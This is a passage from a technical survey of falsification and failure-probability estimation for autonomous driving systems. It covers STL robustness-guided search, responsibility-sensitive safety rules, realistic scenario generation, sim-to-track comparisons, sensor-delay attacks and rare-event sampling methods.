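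The advantage over fully random search probably comes from the array needing only 47 simulations, which leaves most of the budget for a few promising scenes. Covering more pairs probably matters little, because random search would also have included nearly all of them. For two settings with five values each, the probability that 200 random tests miss a given pair of values is $(24/25)^{200}$, or about 0.03%.

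The 2019 study had no random baseline. In its first scene, a pedestrian again crossed in front of a parked car. Of the 195 tests in its array, 67 violated R1, 65 violated R2 and 67 violated R4. Simulated annealing then used 300 more simulations for each requirement, starting from the passing scenes with the smallest margins, and found 5, 8 and 12 more failures, respectively.

The guided phase therefore needed 60 simulations per new failure of R1, while the array had needed about three. The comparison is unfair to the guided phase, because the array had already found the easy failures and annealing started only from scenes that passed. The 2019 results don't isolate the effect of the graded score, because they lack a control that made random changes to the same starting scenes.

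The search ran without an array in the other two scenes. In one, a car runs a red light while the ego vehicle turns left. Annealing found a violation of R4 after 58 simulations. Images from the run show that the system misestimated the other car's position, predicted that the two would miss each other, and braked too late. In the other scene, two cars turn left across each other's paths. After 232 simulations, the search found a run in which the ego vehicle violated R5 by releasing its brakes at 5.46, 5.6 and 5.85 seconds, although a collision was never likely.

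### Starting from still images

Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia's compositional falsification, as Tuncali and colleagues describe it, has two stages. The first runs the perception system on still images and collects candidate errors. The second simulates the whole loop to see which of these errors lead to unsafe driving. Checking an image takes far less computation than simulating a drive, so the first stage can try many more cases. But it can miss failures that take several small errors in a row, none of which would stand out in a single image. The first stage needs no STL robustness because a detector error is a wrong answer about an image. The method doesn't isolate the effect of a graded score.

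VerifAI, a later toolkit from a group that also included Dreossi and Seshia, searches over scene descriptions. Elimelech and colleagues cite it as one of the few earlier tools to do so. It works with Scenic, a language in which a tester describes a driving scenario and leaves some values open. A sampler fills in those values, a simulator runs the scene, and a monitor computes the robustness. VerifAI can run different searches, so whether its results isolate the effect of the graded score depends on the experiment.

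### A trained attacker

Chang and colleagues used Scenic and VerifAI in 2026 to compare two ways of making vehicles crash. The vehicles under test follow hand-written rules for adaptive cruise control and for changing lanes, the latter called MOBIL. Only the attacker, a car that drives in front of them, has learned behavior.

They wrote the requirement in metric temporal logic from the attacker's point of view. Two of the other vehicles must at some moment come closer than a safe distance, and the attacker must stay safe throughout. This reverses the usual signs, so a positive robustness value means the attack worked.

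One attacker learned with soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to set acceleration and steering at every step from 346 lidar values. The other followed a scripted manoeuvre, with parameters chosen by the cross-entropy method, which samples values from a probability distribution and shifts the distribution towards those that scored best. Each method had four runs of 1,000 simulations in a single-lane platoon and on a multi-lane highway.

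| Scenario and method | Counterexamples | Seconds per simulation | Discrepancy | Dispersion | Risk | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platoon, cross-entropy | 528 | 3.6 | 0.111 | 0.954 | 0.174 | 1.067 |
| Platoon, actor-critic | 104 | 7.3 | 0.094 | 0.903 | 0.113 | 0.883 |
| Highway, cross-entropy | 118 | 2.2 | 0.092 | 0.852 | 0.233 | 0.087 |
| Highway, actor-critic | 155 | 7.2 | 0.147 | 0.830 | 0.402 | 0.009 |

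Discrepancy and dispersion measure how evenly the counterexamples cover the range of possible crashes, and lower is better for both. Risk is higher when the crash is more severe. Divergence measures how much the attacker's driving differs from a normal driver's.

In the platoon, the cross-entropy method found five times as many counterexamples as actor-critic. Chang and colleagues think its script may have suited the scenario, which is plausible, since hard braking is most of what an attacker in a single lane can do. On the highway, actor-critic found 31% more counterexamples than the cross-entropy method, and its crashes were more severe. Chang and colleagues call actor-critic more sample-efficient there, and it did find more per simulation, but its simulations took more than three times as long. At the listed speeds, the cross-entropy method would find about 193 counterexamples per hour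 and actor-critic about 77.

The results on diversity are mixed. Actor-critic covered the platoon crashes slightly more evenly by both measures, but on the highway it was worse on discrepancy and slightly better on dispersion. The paper also claims that actor-critic finds more realistic counterexamples, but the evidence is weak because the differences in divergence are smaller than the standard deviations in both scenarios.

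The experiment provides little evidence about robustness as a search objective, because the actor-critic attacker never receives the size of the robustness value. At the end of each run, it gets one reward if the value is positive and another if it isn't. During the run, it also gets small hand-written rewards for moving forward and driving fast. It still found 155 counterexamples in 1,000 simulations. The two methods also differ in what they control and how they learn, and there was no random baseline, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using the size of the robustness value.

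### What changes when the system drives

A perception system's true-or-false output can create the same plateaus as a gear number. If a tool codes $W$ and $D$ in R2 as +1 for true and −1 for false, a run in which the detector loses a pedestrian for 0.9 seconds, when R2 allows 1 second, scores the same as a run with no error at all. Time robustness would show that only 0.1 seconds were left. R1 has a slope because it measures distance, but a missed detection affects that distance only if it changes how the car drives. In one run from the 2018 study, the detector failed to see a white car ahead, but the ego vehicle steered around it anyway. Starting from that run, annealing varied the positions and speeds and found a rear-end collision.

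Traffic also makes masking more likely, because the robustness of R1 is the distance to the closest object in the run. Suppose the ego vehicle passes parked cars at a distance of 1 metre in every run. The score is then 1 whether a pedestrian comes within 6 metres or within 2, so it doesn't guide the search toward the more dangerous run. Targeting one object at a time, as Synthify does with parts of a requirement, avoids this.

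Interchangeable objects cause a different problem by duplicating layouts in the search space. Swapping obstacles 1 and 2 leaves the scene unchanged but gives the optimiser a different list of numbers, so each layout appears six times with three obstacles and 720 times with six. Elimelech and colleagues suspect that this held back Bayesian optimisation in their trials, because its model did not encode that the copies were equivalent.

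Learned policies can also introduce jumps, as when the lidar car switches from passing an obstacle on the left to passing it on the right. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) lists poor generalisation to unfamiliar settings and vulnerability to adversarial inputs among the known weaknesses of learned robot policies. Either weakness could cause an abrupt failure like the learned detector's in the glare example.

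Some driving simulators don't give the same result twice, because traffic, sensor noise or software timing varies. The lidar experiment avoided this by leaving out noise, and the 2019 Sim-ATAV study assumed a deterministic simulator, though Tuncali and colleagues say their approach extends to random ones. Noise makes small differences in robustness unreliable. If two scenes have average margins of 3.0 and 2.5 metres, and each run varies around its average with a standard deviation of 1 metre, a search that runs each scene once will rank them wrongly about 36% of the time. Averaging ten runs of each scene reduces this to 13%, but requires ten times as many runs.

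The number of simulations matters because driving simulations are slow. The running times in the 2019 study imply about 40 seconds per simulation in the pedestrian scene and 150 seconds in the scene with two turning cars. At 150 seconds each, a competition search of 1,500 simulations would take 62 hours, and the usual ten searches would take 26 days. This helps explain why driving studies run so few trials. Chang and colleagues avoided some of the delay by starting their simulator once instead of restarting it for every run, which raised its speed by 83% on a small map but only 6% on a large one.

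Slow simulation is also the best reason to use guided search, but these experiments tested guided search where failures were common. Under uniform sampling, the lidar car crashed about once in 84 to 240 scenes, and a third of the first 195 pedestrian scenes in the 2019 study ended in a collision. At 40 seconds per simulation, random sampling takes under three hours on average to find a failure that occurs in one scene out of 240. It would take about 46 days to find one that occurs in one scene out of 100,000.

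## Whether a falsified driving scenario is a real failure

A negative robustness value means that a simulated trajectory breaks the formula, but the driving policy may not be at fault. A perfect driver might have crashed too, the other cars might have moved in ways real traffic never does, or the simulator's physics might have been wrong.

### Crashes that no driver could avoid

The simplest safety requirement is that the ego vehicle never touches anything. Tuncali and colleagues call their version R1 and warn that a search that controls the other vehicles and uses only R1 as its objective will steer them into the ego vehicle, because a collision makes the robustness value negative. If the other vehicles can move freely enough, the ego vehicle can't escape, whatever its policy. Tuncali and colleagues suggest applying R1 only to stationary objects, or adding assumptions about when the ego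 vehicle should be able to avoid a collision.

Limiting R1 to stationary objects leaves out most traffic, so the assumptions matter more. A constructed example shows their effect. The ego vehicle is driving at 20 m/s when another car pulls into its lane $c$ metres ahead, at a steady 10 m/s. The driving policy reacts after 1 second and then brakes at 5 m/s². The gap shrinks by 10 metres before the braking starts and by another 10 before the speeds match. The smallest gap is therefore $c - 20$, which is also the robustness value for the plain requirement $\mathbf{G}(\text{gap} > 0)$. It can be negative because the model lets the cars overlap.

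An attentive driver who reacts in half a second and brakes just as hard needs only 15 metres. The tester can write this into the requirement as a condition on the other car:

$$(c \ge 15) \rightarrow \mathbf{G}(\text{gap} > 0), \qquad \rho = \max(15 - c,\; c - 20).$$

| Cut-in distance $c$ (m) | Plain requirement | With the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −15 | +10 |
| 10 | −10 | +5 |
| 14 | −6 | +1 |
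| 16 | −4 | −1 |
| 17.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| 19 | −1 | −1 |
| 25 | +5 | +5 |

With the plain requirement, robustness keeps falling as the cut-in distance shrinks, so a search for the worst case ends at the shortest distance the tester allows, where every driver would crash. With the assumption added, those runs pass vacuously. Robustness now rises as the distance shrinks below 17.5 metres, and it is negative only between 15 and 20 metres, where the attentive driver stops in time but the policy doesn't.

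Suppose the developers then fix the policy so that it also reacts in half a second. The smallest gap becomes $c - 15$. Every cut-in shorter than 15 metres still violates the plain requirement, but the value with the assumption is $|c - 15|$, which is never negative.

The result depends on how good a driver the tester assumes. If a careful driver should brake at 8 m/s², the necessary distance falls to 11.25 metres, and the original policy fails at every distance between 11.25 and 20 metres. The robustness value doesn't show which standard is right.

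In this example the assumption concerns only an input, so the tester could restrict the search to distances of at least 15 metres. A formula becomes necessary when the assumption also depends on what the ego vehicle does. The formula "If the other car always keeps the rules, the ego vehicle never collides" holds even if the ego vehicle crashes at 5 seconds, as long as the other car breaks a rule at 8 seconds. A safer formula requires the ego vehicle to avoid collisions until the other car breaks a rule, if it ever does.

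### Safety rules and traffic law

Responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS) provides such standards as a set of mathematical driving rules. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) explains that the rules are meant to make collision avoidance a theorem. The theorem has an assume-guarantee form, so it guarantees safety only under stated assumptions. The RSS following distance has the same form as $d_{\min}$ in the cruise-control study.

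Hekmatnejad, Hoxha and Fainekos (2020), in *Search-based Test-Case Generation by Monitoring Responsibility Safety Rules*, wrote RSS rules for motorway driving in STL. They leave the other vehicles as free as possible and constrain only the ego vehicle. A situation is dangerous when the ego vehicle is too close to another vehicle both lengthwise and sideways. During its reaction time $t_r$, the ego vehicle may not accelerate beyond a limit. After that, it must brake at no less than a minimum rate until the situation is safe again. If $S$ stands for "at least one of the two distances is safe", the lengthwise part is

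$$S\,\overline{\mathbf{R}}_{[0,\,t_r)}\,(\text{acceleration} \le a_{\max}) \;\wedge\; S\,\overline{\mathbf{R}}_{[t_r,\,\infty)}\,(\text{braking} \ge b_{\min}).$$

The operator $\overline{\mathbf{R}}$, a form of "release", requires the condition on its right to hold until $S$ becomes true.

This formula tests the ego vehicle's conduct rather than the outcome. A run passes if the ego vehicle responded properly, even if another car hit it. Ignoring a dangerous cut-in counts as a failure even if luck prevented a crash. The full requirement has separate longitudinal and lateral parts, so a tester can also see which response was missing.

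But a violation may not be serious. Once the situation is dangerous, the margin is a difference in acceleration, so braking at 3.9 m/s² when the rule requires 4 m/s² counts as a failure even if the cars never come close to colliding. Computing the score also means comparing metres with metres per second squared, so the scale problem applies here too.

Traffic law is another source of standards. The survey *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) cites temporal logic versions of motorway and intersection rules, and a tool that uses a language model to translate traffic rules into metric temporal logic. *LawBreaker* (2022) uses formal versions of traffic laws to fuzz driving systems, or test them with many automatically varied inputs. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) combines the RSS distance with the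 critical scenarios of an international standard for testing automated driving.

Traffic laws work better as requirements on the ego vehicle than as assumptions about other road users. If a formula assumes that everyone else obeys the law, the ego vehicle can hit a pedestrian who crosses on a red light without violating the formula, even if it had 50 metres in which to stop. Blame depends on whether the ego vehicle could have avoided the crash once the danger was visible.

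### Keeping the traffic realistic

A scenario can be avoidable and still contain traffic that no real car will ever meet. One remedy is to search only among scenes that a model of real traffic can produce. Bonin, Giacomarra and colleagues (2026) do this with STRELGen, described in *Guiding Neuro-Symbolic Scenario Generation with Spatio-Temporal Logic*. STRELGen uses a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into data resembling its training examples. The model is trained on Argoverse 2, a set of more than 250,000 recorded driving scenes. The model $G$ takes a vector of noise $z$ and the first 5 seconds of a scene, and produces the next 6 seconds of movement for everyone in it.

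The logic, STREL, adds spatial operators to STL, for statements such as "a fast vehicle comes within a set distance of a cyclist". The formulas describe danger, so the search raises the robustness value instead of lowering it. It changes the noise by gradient ascent to maximise

$$\rho\big(\varphi, G(z)\big) - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert z\rVert^2 .$$

The second term penalises noise vectors that the model would rarely draw, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

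Bonin and colleagues tested three formulas on one crowded or varied scene each. Without guidance, about 13.6% of the generated scenarios satisfied the formula, and with guidance 100% did. The second figure is partly built in, because the algorithm draws new noise and starts again whenever an attempt fails. The counts of potential collisions, in which a vehicle comes within 0.9 metres of another road user, are more informative:

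| Dangerous situation | Without guidance (of 30) | With guidance (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| Fast vehicle near a cyclist or pedestrian | 0 | 5 |
| Fast vehicle behind a slow one | 5 | 19 |
| Fast car surrounded by slow ones | 0 | 7 |

The evidence for realism is much thinner. Bonin and colleagues looked at the results and judged them plausible. They also considered adding formulas against sudden turns and overlapping vehicles, but found the penalty on $z$ sufficient. That penalty is an imperfect safeguard because it favours vectors near zero, which are unusual. A vector of $d$ independent standard normal numbers usually has a length close to $\sqrt{d}$. STRELGen produces dangerous traffic, but the experiment included no driving policy, so whether a given policy would cope with that traffic is untested.

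### Assigning roles to the other road users

*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses both fault and realism in one method. The method starts from an ordinary scene and makes a small change that satisfies an STL description of an attack. Each clause of the description may move only one road user, its owner. The method moves the attacker first, while the ego vehicle does not react. It then holds the attack fixed and searches for a response by the ego vehicle, which may begin no sooner than 0.6 seconds after the attack becomes observable.

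In the braking scenario, for instance, the car ahead must brake harder than 3.5 m/s² for a second, and an ego vehicle that doesn't react must hit it. The attack counts as observable once the car has braked harder than 2 m/s² for 0.4 seconds. If the program finds a response that stays on the road and touches nobody, that response is itself the proof that the crash was avoidable. (Zeng and colleagues don't count a car that runs into the ego vehicle from behind.)

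One objection is that the program works out the response using the attacker's future motion, which a driver doesn't know. Zeng and colleagues therefore also tested simple braking in the lane, with the same delay and without that information. Braking prevented a collision in all 284 valid scenarios of their main comparison and never required deceleration above 2.0 m/s².

Zeng and colleagues count a scenario as valid if checking programs that share no code with the specification confirm that the attack happened, that the ego vehicle could avoid it, and that the attacker stayed on the road and hit nobody else. Their method succeeded in 71% of 400 attempts, compared with 57% for the best weighted sum of hand-written objectives. When they let every clause of the specification move both vehicles, the rate fell to 1%, because the easiest way to keep the ego vehicle safe was to move the attacker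 out of its way. Solving for both vehicles at once, while each clause still moved only its own vehicle, lowered the rate only to 66%. But in 41% of the cut-ins, the attacker then collided with an ego vehicle that hadn't reacted, although the specification required only an unsafe gap.

The realism measure compares the accelerations of the generated vehicles with those in recorded traffic. The distance in the table is the average amount, in m/s², by which one set of accelerations must shift to match the other. nuScenes and CommonRoad are the two scene collections.

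| Compared with recorded traffic | nuScenes | CommonRoad |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic (one random half against the other) | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Attackers before the change | 0.47 | 0.04 |
| Attackers after the change | 0.89 | 1.08 |
| Attackers from the best weighted objective | 0.86 | 1.14 |

Attacks inevitably depart somewhat from typical driving. The roles did not make the attackers' accelerations more lifelike than the weighted objective did, but they moved the attackers less, by about 5 metres on average instead of 8 or 9. Measuring acceleration also can't detect when an attacker brakes at a normal rate in a place where no driver would have had any reason to brake.

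A language model can write the specification from a plain-language description. A type checker rejects drafts with errors, such as a clause that lets the ego vehicle respond before the attack is observable, and returns them for repair. Across six language models, 152 of 698 attempts produced a valid scenario, compared with 100 of 698 when the same models wrote optimisation code. But in the comparison Zeng and colleagues had chosen in advance, the lead was only 4 percentage points, with an interval from −8 to +14, so the advantage may be small or absent.

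The scenarios expose weaknesses in learned planners. On the unedited scenes, Diffusion Planner and Flow Planner, two published planning networks, crashed through their own fault or left the road in 0% to 4% of runs. On 100 valid scenarios from each collection, they did so in 6% to 18%. An at-fault crash in one of these scenarios is much better evidence of a defect than a collision from an unrestricted search, because the checks had already shown that the ego vehicle could avoid it. However, the program didn't run either planner while it shaped the attack, so it didn't minimise the robustness of a planner's own driving. In the CommonRoad scenes, Diffusion Planner supplied the ego vehicle's original path, but that path stayed fixed while the program moved the attacker.

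### From the simulator to the test track

Few studies have directly tested whether a simulated failure also happens in a real car. Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, did so with a full-size Lincoln MKZ at GoMentum Station, a test site in California. The car ran Apollo 3.5, an open-source driving system that uses neural networks for perception. The researchers built a detailed copy of part of the site in a simulator and chose a single scenario, in which the car turns right while a pedestrian starts to cross, hesitates and walks on. The requirement was that the car and the pedestrian always stay more than 2.5 metres apart.

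The three variables were the pedestrian's starting time, the distance walked before hesitating, and the length of the pause. VerifAI drew 1,294 combinations at random, so the experiment did not test robustness-guided search. About 2% of the combinations violated the requirement. Fremont and colleagues then mapped the results by robustness value and used the map to pick seven cases for the track. Two had failed in simulation, three had passed but lay near failures on the map, and two had passed and were surrounded by other safe cases.

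| Case | Robustness in simulation (m) | Robustness on the track (m) |
|---|---|---|
| F1 (failed) | −0.27 | −0.44, −0.26, 1.52, 3.69 |
| F2 (failed) | −0.59 | −0.06, 0.74, −0.92, −0.26 |
| M1 (near failures) | 1.55 | 4.70, 5.39 |
| M2 (near failures) | 2.28 | 0.90, 5.51, 11.88, 5.55, 5.98 |
| M3 (near failures) | 3.35 | −0.56, 3.86, 3.23 |
| S1 (safe) | 2.95 | 0.29, 6.00, 5.35 |
| S2 (safe) | 3.45 | 3.86, 6.50 |

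Five of the eight track runs of cases that had failed in simulation were unsafe (62.5%), and in one of them the car hit the pedestrian dummy. Of the 15 runs of the other cases, 14 were safe (93.3%). If the runs were independent, a difference this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The 62.5% is a rough estimate, because its 95% confidence interval is about 24% to 91% and all eight runs came from two cases of one scenario.

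The simulated margin poorly predicted what happened on the track. M3 had a wider margin than S1, yet it produced an unsafe run and S1 didn't. M3's position near failing cases on the map was the better warning. The value also didn't rank the failures by severity. The run that hit the dummy scored −0.44, while a run without contact scored −0.92. Fremont and colleagues measured distance from the centre of the car, which is 2.1 metres from the front bumper but only 0.95 metres from the side. The same distance can therefore mean a crash in front of the car and a clear miss beside it.

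Some of the scatter came from the track equipment, because a person had to start the dummy by hand when a timer ran out. To reduce this effect, Fremont and colleagues simulated four of the track runs five more times each, using the actual timings from the track. They compared the car's paths using the Skorokhod distance, which is the worst deviation between two timed trajectories after allowing for shifts in time. On average, the real path was between 5 and 11 metres or seconds from its simulations. The widest margin among the seven simulated cases was smaller, at 3.45 metres, so the neighbourhood guarantee of the robustness value can't establish that a case found safe in this simulator is also safe on the track.

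The logs nevertheless point to real defects in the driving system. In the crash, Apollo had failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second. In another unsafe run it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car, and in the other four it kept switching between yielding and going first. Eight people needed half a day to set up the scenario and another half day for about 25 runs.

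*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) tested two driving systems in pure simulation, in two mixtures of real and virtual testing, and on a small physical vehicle with a camera and lidar. It identified conditions under which failures in one form of testing do not carry over to another. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) used simulation to choose the least risky tests of a learned controller on a real vehicle, because a failed J-turn can end in a rollover. Tests chosen this way can't show how often simulated failures recur, but they did show which simulated measurements to trust. Geometric measures carried over directly, but rotation rates had to be corrected for speed because the real vehicle peaked at 5.6 m/s and the simulated one at 12.8 m/s. The simulated suspension seemed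 too stiff, with sharp sideways jolts and hardly any body roll, so an STL limit on sideways acceleration could raise false alarms, while a limit on roll could pass a vehicle that would tip over.

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) reviews 235 studies of the differences between simulation and reality. It distinguishes false alarms, where engineers investigate failures caused by the simulator, from false confidence, where the simulation is easier than real driving and hides a failure. Only 61 of the studies report more than one family of measurements, such as sensor accuracy together with safety outcomes, and even these don't establish which differences change a test's verdict. In falsification, a tester can check for a false alarm by repeating the counterexample on a track, but can't do the same for a failure the simulator hides,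 because the search never returns it as a counterexample.

### What nobody wrote down or varied

The specification can also hide failures. The requirement in the track tests, for example, covers only the distance to the pedestrian. Adding requirements helps only if they are correct. Hekmatnejad and colleagues' collision formula for a road with two other cars joins all the distances with "and", so as printed it is violated only if the ego vehicle is too close to both cars at the same moment. This is probably a notation error, but a search that used the printed formula would count a crash with only one car as a pass.

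Comparing a search with a list of known crash types can reveal some of the failures it leaves out. The US road safety agency NHTSA distinguishes 37 situations that lead to crashes. Zeng and colleagues found that 23 of them involve another road user and suit their method, and that their data could express 16, which account for 57.8% of crashes. The data lacked, for example, traffic-light states, reversing cars and parked attackers. They generated valid scenarios for 11 of the 16 types, with only one success each for four of those 11. Robustness values could not have revealed the missing types, because every search was limited to types the data could express.

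Driving tests often leave sensor timing fixed. Xiong and Chang (2026), in *STA*, studied policies that receive a camera image and numbers for speed and route. Their attacker, a network trained by reinforcement learning, can replace either the image or the numbers with the version from ten steps earlier, up to 30 times in a run of at most 50 steps. Each old reading is genuine, but the policy combines it with a current one and acts on a scene that never existed. The comparison attack also learns when to intervene, but it makes small changes to the sensor values instead of delaying them.

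The table gives the percentage of runs in a simulated town with dense traffic that ended in a collision. PPO and SAC are standard reinforcement learning algorithms, and DARRL trains a policy to withstand altered observations. The last policy uses a vision-language model.

| Policy | No attack | Random delays to both inputs | Altered sensor values | Learned delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 6.8 | 12.0 | 16.8 | 35.6 |
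| SAC | 2.8 | 5.2 | 16.8 | 18.2 |
| DARRL | 2.8 | 6.8 | 32.2 | 18.6 |
| Vision-language | 2 | 2 | 2 | 62 |

Altering only the sensor values caused no more crashes in the vision-language policy than no attack at all. DARRL was more vulnerable to altered values than to delays, so testing it with delays alone would have understated the danger. Random delays did little harm to most of the policies. The high crash rates therefore apply when an attacker chooses the timing of the delays, and ordinary network lag may be much less dangerous.

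The attacker received a reward only for collisions, so the study doesn't show whether STL robustness would have guided the search better. A falsification tool could include the delays as inputs and keep the same requirement, but the search would become far larger. With three choices at each of 50 steps (delay the image, delay the numbers or do nothing), there are about $7 \times 10^{23}$ sequences before the limit of 30 delays excludes any. The tester would also have to assume which delays the car's hardware can produce, for the same reason as with the other drivers. Without that assumption, the search could withhold the camera image until the car crashed.

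## Estimating how often a driving system fails

A counterexample shows that a system can fail, but not how often it will. A cut-in that makes a driving policy fail has the same robustness value whether it happens on every commute or once in the lifetime of a fleet. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) separates falsification, which looks for individual failures, from estimating the probability of failure, which requires accounting for all of them.

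A guided search that finds no counterexample is even weaker evidence about the failure rate. Pedrielli, Chotaliya and colleagues (2021) point out in *Part-X* that such searches are fast because they concentrate on part of the search space, so their simulations provide little information about the rest. In Lidén Eddeland and colleagues' deceptive system, 17 of 20 robustness-guided searches, each with 1,000 simulations, missed a failing region that 1,000 uniform draws would miss only about once in 23,000 attempts. If $N$ uniform draws all pass, the failing share of the search space is below about $3/N$ with 95% confidence, but a guided search gives no such bound.

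### How guidance distorts a failure count

Suppose 1% of cut-ins in ordinary traffic are short, and a driving policy crashes in 10% of the short ones and in none of the others. The true crash rate is 0.1% of all cut-ins. Short cut-ins have low robustness, so a guided search soon concentrates on them and uses 900 of its 1,000 simulations there. About 90 simulations end in a crash, and the resulting rate of 9% is 90 times the true rate.

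Importance sampling corrects this by weighting each run. If ordinary traffic produces the scenario $x$ with probability $p(x)$ and the search samples it with probability $q(x)$, the estimate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[x_i \text{ fails}]\;\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

Here the search samples short cut-ins 90 times too often, so each crash counts as 1/90. The 90 crashes then add up to 1, which gives the correct failure rate of 1 in 1,000. This correction requires each run's probability both under the search and in real driving, but *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) notes that realistic test set-ups rarely have an explicit model of how likely each scenario is.

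A method that searches for failures can make a driving system crash far more often than randomly drawn noise would. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) tested a commercial planner for self-driving trucks in a scenario where a car cuts in and random noise shifts the truck's estimate of the car's position. The truck never crashed in 2,000 simulations with noise drawn from their noise model, so its crash rate under that model is probably below 0.15%. Adaptive stress testing, which trains an attacker to choose likely noise that causes a collision, produced crashes in 94.6% of 300 runs. A diffusion model repeatedly retrained on the noise sequences that brought the vehicles closest together produced crashes in 3.1% of 300 runs.

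The planner was the same throughout, so the last two percentages measure the search methods. Changing only the attacker's learning rate during tuning moved its crash rate from 3% to 96%. Its crashes also needed far less likely noise than the diffusion model's, with an average log-probability of −2870 compared with −1491. The plain simulations allow a fair comparison between planners, and in them a simple textbook driver model crashed in 40.1% of its runs.

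Duplicates can also distort a count. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) describes a set of 52 scenarios of which only 4 were distinct. The other 48 differed from those 4 only in objects that did not affect how the ego vehicle drives.

### Splitting a rare failure into levels

Adaptive multilevel splitting estimates a small probability without changing the noise, so it needs no weights. It treats the robustness value as a ladder. Reaching zero from an ordinary run may be very unlikely, but reaching the next rung down from the current one is not. With two intermediate thresholds $\gamma_1 > \gamma_2 > 0$, the probability of failure is

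$$P(\rho < 0) = P(\rho < \gamma_1)\; P(\rho < \gamma_2 \mid \rho < \gamma_1)\; P(\rho < 0 \mid \rho < \gamma_2).$$

Innes and Ramamoorthy (2024), in *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations*, apply the method to STL as follows:

1. Simulate $N$ runs with ordinary random noise and compute the robustness value of each.
2. Set the threshold so that the $K$ safest runs lie at or above it, and discard those runs.
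3. Replace each discarded run with a copy of a randomly chosen survivor, up to the moment when the survivor's robustness first fell below the threshold. Simulate the rest of the copy with fresh noise.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the threshold reaches zero.
5. Multiply the fractions that survived each stage, and multiply the result by the fraction of the final runs that violate the specification.

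In a constructed example, a driving system follows a braking car in 1,000 runs. The robustness value of each run is the smallest gap between the two cars minus 5 metres. The first two thresholds are set to keep the 100 runs with the lowest values.

| Level | Threshold (m) | Runs below it, of 1,000 | Estimated probability so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 4 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0 | 50 | 0.0005 |

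The estimated failure probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.05, or one failure in 2,000 runs. Computing it took 1,000 full simulations and 1,800 restarts. Plain sampling with 2,800 full simulations would find 1.4 failures on average, and none about a quarter of the time. The standard error of the plain sampling estimate would be about 85% of the true value, compared with 19% for splitting if the runs at each level were independent.

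The runs are not quite independent, because copies of the same survivor share a beginning. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) describes the product as unbiased under the ideal assumption of independent runs. If most copies descend from a few survivors, the real error can be much larger than 19%.

Step 3 works best for "always" requirements whose verdict at each moment depends only on the past and present. The running minimum can't rise, so every copy stays below the threshold. With "eventually" requirements, a later success can raise the value again. The simulator must also save and restore its whole state, which for a learned driving system includes the memory of any object tracker. The rest of the run must include some randomness, because a deterministic simulator would continue every copy in the same way. Subset simulation, a related method that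 *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) distinguishes from splitting, uses Markov chain Monte Carlo instead. It can make small random changes to the scenario's parameters and keep those that stay below the threshold.

### Rare traffic violations in a lane change

Innes and Ramamoorthy tested splitting on a four-second motorway scene. The ego vehicle must change lanes to avoid a stationary obstacle while one car cuts into the overtaking lane and another merges from the right. The only randomness is in perception. A statistical model, fitted to 65,500 examples of a neural-network lidar detector's output, determines which vehicles the system misses and how far off its position estimates are. An optimisation program controls the steering and braking.

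The four requirements formalise rules from the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, so a violation is not necessarily a crash. Splitting started with 250 runs and discarded 25 at each stage. The reference values come from 100,000 plain simulations.

| Rule | Reference | Splitting | Plain sampling (250 runs) | Fixed importance sampler | Learned importance sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | $9.1\times10^{-3}$ | $8.8\times10^{-3}$ | $1.2\times10^{-2}$ | $1.4\times10^{-8}$ | $7.1\times10^{-6}$ |
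| Don't brake unnecessarily | $2.0\times10^{-3}$ | $1.5\times10^{-3}$ | 0 | $2.8\times10^{-8}$ | $7.6\times10^{-22}$ |
| Don't hold up traffic | $3.6\times10^{-3}$ | $4.7\times10^{-3}$ | 0 | $2.0\times10^{-8}$ | $4.4\times10^{-18}$ |
| Don't drive faster than the lane to the left | $4.8\times10^{-5}$ | $3.5\times10^{-4}$ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The splitting estimates are off by 3%, 25% and 31% for the first three rules, and the estimate for the most rarely violated rule is about seven times too high. The reference value for that rule is based on only about five violations, but the splitting estimate is still three times the upper end of the reference value's 95% interval, which is roughly $1.2\times10^{-4}$.

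The importance samplers did far worse. The fixed one was set to miss half of all obstacles, which made its runs so different from ordinary ones that a few importance weights dominated the estimate. The learned one found more violations of the traffic-flow rule as training went on, but its probability estimate fell. Innes and Ramamoorthy conclude that it had concentrated on a small set of unlikely failures. Their earlier version of this sampler, in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022), had worked well on automated braking, so success in one scenario does not reliably predict success in another.

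The comparison with plain sampling is less fair. Splitting keeps 90% of its runs at each stage, so it takes about 45 stages and 1,100 restarts to reach a probability of $9.1\times10^{-3}$, and about 94 stages and 2,400 restarts to reach $4.8\times10^{-5}$. Plain sampling used 250 runs. By chance, it also found no violations of the traffic-flow rule over the five repetitions, although four or five were expected and the probability of finding none was about 1%. Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that the varying number of simulations complicates comparisons and plan to compare methods at equal effort.

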